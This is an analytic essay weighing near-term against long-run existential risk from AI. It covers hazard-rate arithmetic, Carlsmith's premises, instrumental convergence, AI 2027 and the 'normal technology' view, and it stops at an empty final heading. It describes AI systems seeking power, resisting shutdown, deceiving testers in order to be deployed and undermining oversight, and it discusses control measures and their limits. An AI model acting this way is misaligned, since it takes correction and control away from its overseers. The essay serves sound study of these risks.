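# The case for and against existential risk from advanced AI, in the next decade and over many decades

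## Existential risk and how its probability is spread over time

Existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In 1863, Samuel Butler raised the possibility that machines could dominate humanity, and Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Irving J. Good each returned to it between 1950 and 1966 (Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*). Philosophers began to study the risk systematically in the early 2000s, and it was widely debated in public after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

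Much of the argument over existential risk from advanced AI is about timing. Some people put most of the probability in the next ten years, some spread it over centuries, and some think it is close to zero at any date.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Much later work builds on the definition of existential risk in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which covers any outcome that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. An *existential catastrophe*, then, is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A disaster that killed billions of people would not qualify if the survivors could recover.

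*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides existential risk into separate endpoints. Extinction means that no living humans remain. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people might stay numerous and even prosperous, but they have no real influence over the future and no realistic way to regain it. Evidence for one endpoint does not establish another. For example, a process that destroyed global institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everyone, because human populations live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees.

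Authors differ on which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne define doom to include extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political control but allow people considerable freedom in their personal lives. As they note, the stricter the definition of doom, the lower its probability, so two estimates can differ even if their authors disagree only about the definition.

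Because an existential catastrophe must be permanent, it can be hard to tell when one has happened. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a totalitarian takeover, made possible by AI, that looks certain to last forever. Someone writing shortly afterwards could not know that it would. A forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 is therefore a forecast that recovery will become impossible by then, though people alive at the time might not recognize that it has.

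### Advanced AI, its arrival and the risk that follows

"Advanced AI" is a loose term for several overlapping ideas. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI about as capable as a human across most kinds of mental work. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Transformative AI* is defined by its effects and means AI able to change civilization drastically. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, suggests some markers for it, such as doubling the global rate of technological progress, making half of all people permanently unemployable, or being able to take over from humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend.

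None of these thresholds is sharp. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can usefully plan for it, but once the mist thickens around them, they struggle to say when they entered it.

A person's *AI timelines* are their probability distribution over the date when AI of a stated level will arrive. A single year summarizes this distribution poorly. Someone can think 2030 is the most likely year and still think the AI will probably not have arrived by then, because so much of the probability is spread over later years.

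*Conditional risk* is the chance of catastrophe given that advanced AI arrives, or given that it arrives in a particular year. It can vary a good deal with the year. Ord points out that the world would be least prepared for an early arrival, which would be a reason to estimate a higher conditional risk for 2028 than for 2060.

These pieces combine in a simple way. To find the chance of catastrophe by some year T, take each year t in which advanced AI might arrive, multiply the chance of arrival in that year by the chance that catastrophe then follows by T, and add up the results:

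P(catastrophe by T) = sum over all t up to T of [ P(AI arrives in t) × P(catastrophe by T, given arrival in t) ]

Suppose, for simplicity, that advanced AI has a 30% chance of arriving in 2030, a 20% chance of arriving in 2035, and no chance of arriving in any other year through 2036. An arrival in 2030 has a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe by the end of 2036, while an arrival in 2035 has only a 5% chance because harm has less time to develop. The total probability of catastrophe by then is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.07, or 7%.

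AI below the chosen threshold for "advanced" might also do irreversible damage, a possibility Kasirzadeh takes seriously. Anyone who sets a high threshold therefore has to add a separate term for the probability of a catastrophe before AI reaches it.

### How risk adds up over the years

*Cumulative probability* is the chance that an event happens by a given date, called the forecast's *time horizon*. The *hazard rate* is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not already happened.

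If a 10% risk of catastrophe over ten years is the same every year, the hazard rate is about 1.05% a year, slightly more than the 1% found by dividing by ten. The yearly chances of survival have to multiply to 0.9, so each is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895. If that rate held for a century, the chance of survival would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, and the cumulative risk would be about 65%. The cumulative risk is less than the 100% found by adding ten 10% risks because each decade's risk applies only if humanity has survived the decades before.

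Economists often use a continuous version of the same arithmetic, in which hazards over short intervals add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year this adds up to an H of 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe is about 11%.

The 65% figure for a century assumes that the hazard rate stays constant. If the hazard instead halves every decade, the first decade still carries a 10% risk, but the cumulative hazard over all future time is only twice that of the first decade. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then 0.9 squared, or 81%, so the total risk never exceeds 19%.

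*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states that humanity has some chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if the area under the hazard curve, the graph of the hazard rate against time, is finite. Any constant hazard rate above zero makes that area infinite. So anyone who puts the long-run probability of catastrophe well below 100% must expect the hazard rate to fall toward zero eventually.

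The hazard in a person's forecast can fall without the world becoming any safer, though. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that advanced AI brings a hazard of 10% a year, and an 80% chance that it brings none. Their forecast hazard is 2% in the first year after advanced AI arrives. After ten years without a catastrophe, it falls to about 0.8%, only because those years are evidence that AI brings no hazard.

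The hazard, meaning the risk of extinction per unit of time, can also rise. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model of "mounting" risk, in which the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Because consumption grows exponentially in the model, the hazard rises linearly. The expected time to extinction is √(π / 2εg), where g is the growth rate and ε measures how strongly the hazard depends on consumption. Doubling the growth rate shortens this time by about 29%. The model assumes that nobody acts to reduce the risk, and under that assumption extinction is eventually certain.

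Gan distinguishes *state hazard*, which accumulates as long as a model of a given capability is in the world, from *step hazard*, which comes with each advance to a stronger model. If developers stopped improving their systems, step hazard would end, but state hazard would keep accumulating.

### Two forecasters with the same long-run total

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, are sure that advanced AI will arrive before 2500. Both think it has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, regardless of when it arrives, and both expect any catastrophe to follow almost at once. They disagree only about when the AI will arrive.

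| Period | Ana: chance of arrival in period | Ana: cumulative risk by end | Ana: average yearly hazard | Ben: chance of arrival in period | Ben: cumulative risk by end | Ben: average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2039 | 80% | 16% | 1.3% | 5% | 1% | 0.08% |
| 2040–2099 | 18% | 19.6% | 0.07% | 15% | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2100–2499 | 2% | 20% | 0.001% | 80% | 20% | 0.05% |

Ana and Ben both put the probability of doom at 20% when no date is attached. Yet Ana's yearly hazard is about seventeen times Ben's until 2040, and Ben's is more than thirty times Ana's after 2100. Ana's near-term view also can't be recovered from her 19.6% estimate for 2100 by assuming a constant hazard, which would imply a risk of less than 4% by 2040, when her actual figure is 16%.

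The cumulative probability of a catastrophe can't fall as the time period gets longer, so a person's estimate for 2040 is a minimum for their estimate over all time. Someone who says 5% "ever" therefore disagrees with Ana's 16% by 2040, provided they mean the same thing by catastrophe. But an undated 20% is compatible with anything from zero to 20% by 2040, so it doesn't show how urgent the problem is.

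People often ask about the risk without specifying a date, usually as "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability of a disastrous outcome from AI. In the forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King writes that people use it to mean, among other things, the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that people die shortly after AGI or superintelligence arrives, if it arrives. By King's account, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for the chance that AI ever kills everyone. Cappelen and colleagues use a time frame of a few thousand years, so their estimate of P(doom) can differ from someone else's estimate for 2100 without contradicting it.

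The probability that humanity will ever go extinct, from any cause, is uninformative. Greaves observes that humanity cannot last forever, because the universe will one day run out of usable energy, and concludes that only premature extinction should count as a catastrophe.

### Three disagreements behind one number

Even people who give the same estimate for the same date can have different reasons for it. Ben puts the risk before 2040 at 1% because he doubts that advanced AI will arrive by then. Cora accepts Ana's 80% chance of arrival before 2040 but also puts the risk at 1%, because she thinks advanced AI is fairly safe, with a conditional risk of 1.25%. Dev accepts both Ana's arrival dates and her 20% conditional risk, but expects the harm to take decades to build, so that only a sixteenth of the risk from an early arrival falls before 2040, which again gives 1%.

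Ben, Cora and Dev have different *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. Ben's crux is when advanced AI arrives, so a sudden jump in AI capabilities should worry him. The same jump should not change Cora's estimate, since she already expected it. Her crux is how dangerous the AI is once it exists, and evidence that developers cannot control what their systems aim at would bear on that. Dev's crux is how quickly harm follows. A calm first decade with advanced AI would reassure Cora, and Ana even more, but not Dev, who would have expected it anyway.

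Kasirzadeh gives the fullest account of this last disagreement by distinguishing two types of risk. The *decisive* hypothesis is that catastrophe would be an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller disruptions caused by AI would gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust, until a modest shock set off a collapse from which civilization could not recover. The final collapse may be fast, but the loss of resilience before it takes years, during which observers may see only a series of apparently separate social problems.

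Conditional risk also depends on what people do in response. One reader of King's post objected that people quote p(doom) as if it were a physical constant, when it might be far lower under effective global regulation than if nobody acts. So two people who agree about the technology can still give different numbers if only one of them expects governments to step in.

### Kinds of evidence

Advanced AI has not yet caused an existential catastrophe, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Different kinds of evidence concern different parts of the formula. Measurements of current AI systems, and forecasts based on them, mostly concern the date of arrival. Theoretical arguments about the goals AI systems might acquire, and tests of how present systems behave, concern the conditional risk. In surveys and forecasting tournaments, people estimate the combined probability, sometimes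 for several dates, and real groups of forecasters differ in roughly the way Ana and Ben do. Economists use models to work out what follows from an assumed hazard rate, but this does not establish that the assumption is true.

Kasirzadeh notes that the numerical methods are weak because data on an unprecedented event are scarce or unreliable, and because a single figure captures little of a threat with many interacting parts. Scenarios and expert interviews can describe those parts in much more detail, but they do not produce a probability to put into the formula.

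## Arguments for catastrophe within about a decade

Ana, the hypothetical forecaster who places most of her 20% risk before 2040, needs reasons to think both that advanced AI is dangerous and that it will arrive soon. Most of the philosophical work is about the danger. The reasons for expecting advanced AI soon are newer and depend more on how AI companies now work.

### Six premises and their product

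The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) sets out a widely discussed step-by-step version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also model the world well enough to work out how gaining power over people would affect those objectives. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, makes plans but lacks the third property because its model of the world covers only the board.

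Carlsmith divides the path from such systems to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. Carlsmith reported their combined answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

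| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that would not, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
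| 5. The problem grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave 1% when they estimated the overall probability directly, five times what their separate answers imply. They were more confident than Carlsmith that people will build these systems and that the systems will be hard to align. Premise 5 lowers their total the most. They thought it very unlikely that failures costing a trillion dollars would lead to humanity's disempowerment, and gave this a probability of 5%, an eighth of Carlsmith's figure. Carlsmith moved only slightly toward their numbers. He did not find the written arguments persuasive, and he regards premise 6 as largely a question of ethics, where a forecasting record does not help much.

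Carlsmith considered his 5% estimate uncertain. Using low and high probabilities for the six premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he did not publish new figures for the premises. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reported an estimate of 3%, using numbers he had chosen before looking at Carlsmith's. He later thought it should be nearer 4%.

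Multiplying the probabilities of many premises may give too low a total, because people hesitate to give any single premise a probability close to 100%. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that 5% amounts to being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Carlsmith tried the argument again with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and still got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

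### Would such systems seek power?

Premises 3 and 4 rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue them. Power is the main example. An AI system trying to cure a disease could do more with extra computers and money, and could do nothing if someone switched it off. Carlsmith thinks this separates AI from other dangerous technologies, since a power-seeking system could resist people's efforts to stop it, while nuclear contamination is only hard to clean up.

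Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the argument needs a much stronger claim than its defenders have established. It needs a wide range of AI agents to want so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity. Even if power would help many agents reach their goals, they may not pursue it, because they have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. And an agent that does pursue power might want only a modest amount.

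Defenders usually fill this gap by arguing that training will produce badly misaligned goals. Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. One simulated agent, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. A goal that worked in training can also go wrong in a new setting. An agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad accepts these examples but notes that they mostly come from very simple systems. He argues that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

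That test shows that the model can identify the right answer, which is weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do with real power. Carlsmith is partly concerned about systems that know exactly what their testers want and behave well in order to be deployed. But he also calls such deception "a fairly specific behavior" that requires a particular pattern of incentives, which is one reason he gives premise 3 a probability of only 40%.

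There is also a mathematical version of the argument. Alexander Turner and colleagues defined an agent's power in a state *s* as its average ability to get reward from there onward:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each later step relative to the one before. E is the average over the different rewards the agent might have. They proved that states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among states.

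A simple example shows why this matters for shutdown. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down or enter a room with three places where it could stay forever, and each of the four outcomes has a different reward, assigned at random. Shutdown has the highest reward only a quarter of the time, so the agent does better by staying on three times out of four.

In his best objection, Thorstad replaces the example's single shutdown state with nine harmless ones, such as counting sheep in nine different ways. The best outcome is then a harmless one nine times out of twelve, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep. Replying that a clever agent would see the nine states as equivalent means giving up counting states as a guide to what agents want. Developers also don't assign rewards at random. Similarly, it was not just luck that Thorstad came to value helping an old lady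 across the street over robbing her.

Thorstad's objection seems right about the theorems, which reveal little about the goals that training produces. It does less damage to Carlsmith's argument as a whole, because his fourth premise requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power harmfully, and he never treated that step as proven. Thorstad gives good reasons for a lower conditional risk, but the lack of a proof of danger doesn't show that these systems are safe. His objection also applies equally to systems built in 2030 and in 2130, so it is a reason to lower estimates of both near-term and later risk.

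### The case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will almost certainly die. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing goals into it directly, and many different goals could lead to the same good performance. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the system's goals to differ from the intended ones in ways that hardly matter while it is weak. Once it is far more capable than people, it could pursue those goals at humanity's expense and resist correction, so developers would not get a second try.

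This raises the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises 3, 4 and 5 to close to 100%. The chance of catastrophe by a given date then nearly equals the chance that someone builds superintelligence by that date. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know when that will be. They think waiting twenty years would make superintelligence safer only if developers used the time to find different methods.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) objects that the book relies on philosophical argument and thought experiments. He notes that a system can be opaque without having aims of its own. Current models also tend to flatter their users, which looks more like excessive deference than a drive for power. He reports that standard techniques have reduced rates of catastrophic failure year after year.

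Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that good behavior from a weak system is little evidence of how a system would act if it could get away with behaving badly. But this reply also makes their claim very hard to test before superintelligence exists. Their argument is a reason to take a high conditional risk seriously, but near-certainty would require a much better understanding of how training shapes goals than anyone has.

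### Bringing the date closer

Carlsmith's calculation depends on the date mainly through premise 1, which he gives a 65% chance, that such systems become feasible by his chosen date. His other five premises multiply to 7.9%, which is the risk if the systems become feasible. A first estimate for an earlier date multiplies that 7.9% by the chance that they become feasible by then, instead of by 65%. The 20% and 60% below are illustrations.

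| Assumptions | Feasible by end of 2036 | Conditional risk | Catastrophe by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, Carlsmith's other premises | 20% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Fast progress, Carlsmith's other premises | 60% | 7.9% | 4.7% |
| Fast progress, premise 3 raised from 40% to 60% | 60% | 11.9% | 7.1% |
| Fast progress, superforecasters' other premises | 60% | 0.26% | 0.16% |

For comparison, spreading Carlsmith's original 5% evenly over the years to 2070 gives about 1% a decade. The figures for 2036 are somewhat too high, because if a system becomes feasible only in 2035, there is little time left for the remaining steps.

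The third row is included because an early date also affects premise 3. In explaining his 40%, Carlsmith notes that "50 years is a long time to make progress" on controlling what AI systems aim at. A ten-year horizon leaves much less time for that progress.

Tripling the chance that advanced AI arrives early triples the estimated risk. Replacing Carlsmith's probabilities for his later premises with the superforecasters' divides the estimate by thirty, or by about six if their direct answer of 1% better reflects their views. So a short timeline alone is not enough for a high estimate.

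### AI that speeds up AI research

The main reason to expect advanced AI soon is that AI may do more and more of the work of improving AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen at a fictional American company, OpenBrain. OpenBrain concentrates on models that are good at AI research and uses them internally. By early 2026, these models speed up its algorithmic progress by 50%, so a year's progress takes eight months. The improved methods go into the next model, which speeds up the work further.

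The next big milestone in *AI 2027* is a "superhuman coder", which Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, described on the Lawfare podcast as an AI as good as the best human coder but much faster and cheaper. In 2027, the superhuman coder arrives first, then an AI that can do a researcher's whole job, then superintelligence, all within months of one another. A model called Agent-4 begins to undermine human oversight while preparing to shape its successor, Agent-5. In the ending where the company keeps racing, AI eventually wipes out humanity. *AI 2027* also has a more hopeful ending, so El Louadi is wrong to describe it as a prediction of almost certain doom. In the AXRP podcast episode *50* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing. That median had moved later by publication, but the team still saw 2027 as one of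 the most likely years, which is a weaker claim than expecting the events by then.

El Louadi's strongest objection is that nobody has seen an AI system sustain self-improvement without human direction. Writing in November 2025, he argued that people had designed every major advance, that progress had followed smooth curves, and that each improvement was costing more. He based the claim about cost on research spending, which grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, and on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, where yearly gains shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But exam scores can't go above 100%, so gains were bound to shrink as models approached the top.

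The smooth curves don't settle much either. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, agrees in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that progress will be continuous, but replies that exponential growth is continuous too. AI has been speeding up research at the leading companies in 2026, so the first part of the mechanism is no longer hypothetical, though El Louadi can still say that no one has shown the process running away.

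Whether AI progress becomes self-sustaining depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next. Suppose one unit of progress leads to *r* further units, each of which leads to *r* more. If *r* is one half, the total comes to 1 / (1 − ½) = 2 units, and the process fades out. If *r* is 1 or more, progress keeps building until something else, such as a shortage of computing power, limits it. Carlsmith warned that people need to justify assuming that this feedback loop explodes instead of petering out, and he did not rely on that assumption.

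The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has become a little more cautious about speed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The project also now accounts for the time developers need to train a new model before they benefit from better methods, which makes a very fast take-off less likely. Slow adoption in the wider economy matters less, because AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works.

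### Less time to prepare, and more reason to hurry

A fast loop would also make the AI more dangerous when it arrives. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to give "warning shots", such as lying to people or trying to break out of a contained environment. These warnings are a large part of why he hopes developers will fix problems before they become disastrous. But fixes take time, and if a year's progress takes a month, developers might see a warning and still build a much stronger system before they understand what went wrong. In *AI 2027*, the public also sees each advance late, because the company keeps its best models for internal use.

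One advantage of an early arrival is that advanced AI built in 2030 would probably resemble the models that safety researchers are studying now. Much of their work might be of little use for an AI built on unknown principles in 2090. Carlsmith touches on this point when he says that timelines affect how much we can learn from present systems.

Competition discourages developers from using the time they have to work on alignment. That work takes effort away from making systems more capable, so a company that fears losing its lead may cut back on it, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. The stakes are higher between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country racing to superintelligence could be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI itself. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain could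 not safely pause for long, because its leading American rivals are only three to nine months behind and China could speed up its own research by nearly 50% by stealing OpenBrain's model.

Still, competition does not always lead to carelessness. Drug companies also compete to be first, but their products are reasonably safe, which Carlsmith suggests may be due to regulation, legal liability and market pressure. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and the AI Futures Project concedes that it was probably wrong to have China centralize its AI companies by mid-2026 in its scenario. Competition is also a reason to expect catastrophe later on. Carlsmith points out that, unless someone prevents it, more and more groups will be able to build dangerous systems as time passes, and any one of them might be careless.

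### Why the yearly chance of arrival might peak

Some of the growth behind recent AI progress can't last. In *AI 2027*, annual spending on data centers doubles to $400 billion during 2025. If spending kept doubling every year, it would reach $12.8 trillion in 2030, about a tenth of what the world now produces in a year. Investors would have to see enormous returns before then to keep paying, and power plants and chip factories take years to build.

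A slowdown matters because progress depends on how fast computing power *grows*. In the AI Futures Project's model, every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adds the same number of points to an index of AI capability. A tenfold increase takes about 20 months if computing power grows fourfold a year. If growth slows to twofold a year, it takes about 40 months, so computing power contributes half as much progress each year. If nobody knows how capable an AI has to be to count as "advanced", slower progress makes AI less likely to reach that level in any given year.

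One of the project's forecasters gives estimates that fit this pattern. He puts a 60% chance on an "Automated Coder" by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Counting from mid-2026, his estimates imply that it has about a 23% chance of arriving each year until 2030. If it has not arrived by then, the chance falls to about 13% a year for the next five years.

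Slower growth in computing may not be the only reason for that fall, since reaching 2030 without an Automated Coder would also suggest that the problem is harder than it looked. The peak might not appear at all if AI is doing most of the research by 2030, because better methods might then make up for the slower growth in computing. All the project's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slowed it before 2030, some of the probability now placed on the next few years would move into the 2030s and beyond.

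## Arguments that the danger is gradual, distant or very small

People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe within a decade hold different views. Some think AI will change the world slowly enough for people to stay in control of it. Others expect no takeover but think people could lose control gradually, over many decades. A few put the risk close to zero at any date. Slow change mostly affects when the danger would come, though readers often take evidence of it as evidence that the risk is tiny. In some accounts, the slow spread of AI is itself the danger.

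### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Sayash Kapoor and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to transform the economy too. They think this will take decades, because a better model has to pass through several stages before it changes much outside the lab.

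*Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider spread of its use, which may require companies to reorganize and governments to change laws. A breakthrough speeds up invention but leaves the later stages about as slow as before. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

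The figures for AI looked similar at first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In testing, it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made, because one of its inputs was whether they had prescribed antibiotics.

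The AI Futures Project replies that this evidence comes from the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. Narayanan and Kapoor responded to such figures in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. A survey by the American Medical Association had found that most doctors use AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

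Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about doctors, at least for those years. But doctors' use of AI matters much less to the risk of catastrophe than adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, which is the AI Futures Project's main concern. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large gap if the question is whether AI could end civilization.

### Speed limits on learning from the real world

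A program called AlphaZero played chess against itself and within a few hours became better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better software allowed more driving, and the driving produced data for better software. But this took over two decades, because letting the cars learn by crashing would have been too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delay wherever errors could cause serious harm. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy may also require experiments on people, and societies will not let AI developers run those as fast as they like.

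The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. On this view, the twenty years reflect poor *data efficiency* (how much a system learns from each example), and there is no reason to think AI must stay worse at this than people.

This answer works well for driving but less well for drug trials, since a side effect that appears after five years takes five years to observe, however intelligent the observer is. In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) uses medical trials as his main example of a limit that no lab can remove, because they often need thousands of people and 10–15 years. But a system trying to gain power would not need an approved drug. Hacking, for instance, gives quick feedback, so the slowest kinds of learning may not be the ones that matter for a takeover.

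The keynote also presents newer evidence about reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can give it only those. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which makes it nearly useless unless someone checks its work. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

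That helps explain why businesses have been slow to automate, but it is less reassuring about attacks, where one success may be enough. A system that breaks into a network on 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of getting in at least once in five independent tries.

Narayanan also argues that faster coding has a limited effect on software work. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the job to begin with, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and taking responsibility for it. Even if AI made coding instant, the whole job would be only 1.5 times as fast. Yet in November 2026 the evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with AI assistance causing roughly 80% of the speed-up, which would be about a 1.8-fold gain from AI. AI research may divide its time differently from ordinary software work, but the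 estimate suggests that AI is helping with more than a third of the research work.

### Power rather than intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "superintelligence" is confusing and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so an AI system should be compared with people who are using AI.

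Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. In their view, the danger comes if rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. People worried about superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will get power, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from getting power. They suggest audits, monitoring, strict limits on what each system can access, and automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock market. In their newsletter they say that controlling AI this way "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

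Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends partly on market incentives. The self-driving car company Cruise deployed more aggressively than its competitor Waymo, lost its license and fell behind, which they attribute partly to its safety record. They admit that social media went differently, because it is much harder to trace a particular harm to a recommendation algorithm than to a car.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made their view testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, and that good human forecasters are already close to that limit. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level, or why there should be a single human level. Someone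 writing in 1980 might have taken the accuracy of professional pundits as the limit, before Philip Tetlock identified superforecasters and others found ways to combine their judgments.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they never meant a fixed limit. They said that better polls and software improve human forecasts too, and that they claim only that enormous amounts of computation do not improve forecasting the way they improve chess. This reply is reasonable, but it makes their prediction harder to refute, since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people who use AI. It also leaves a problem for human control, because they concede that in chess a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. If more kinds of work become like chess, people overseeing AI will often be approving decisions that nobody can usefully check.

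The AI Futures Project agrees that control measures are valuable while AI is near human level, but worries about what happens once AI passes that level. Similarly, ordinary computer security is good enough against most criminals, but a country facing a hostile intelligence service also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal.

### How the two sides have moved

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in AI research that drives the scenario in *AI 2027*. In a footnote they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 Narayanan was presenting their framework as correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity. His example was recursive self-improvement, which he said companies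 could achieve in the lab.

Narayanan still doubts that self-improvement by AI would change much at once. A company could claim self-improvement because its model had tried thousands of small changes to its own design and kept the ones that worked. Replacing the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI would be a far bigger achievement. He expects the economy to change over a couple of decades, whatever happens in AI labs.

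By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), the *AI 2027* team now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will most likely arrive in 2027, mainly because of METR's estimate. Salvaggio (2026) gives that estimate less weight in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, noting that Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public.

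The normal-technology view is a reason to expect little risk by 2036, but it offers much less guidance for a forecast to 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's and say they do not know what comes after it.

### Losing control without a takeover

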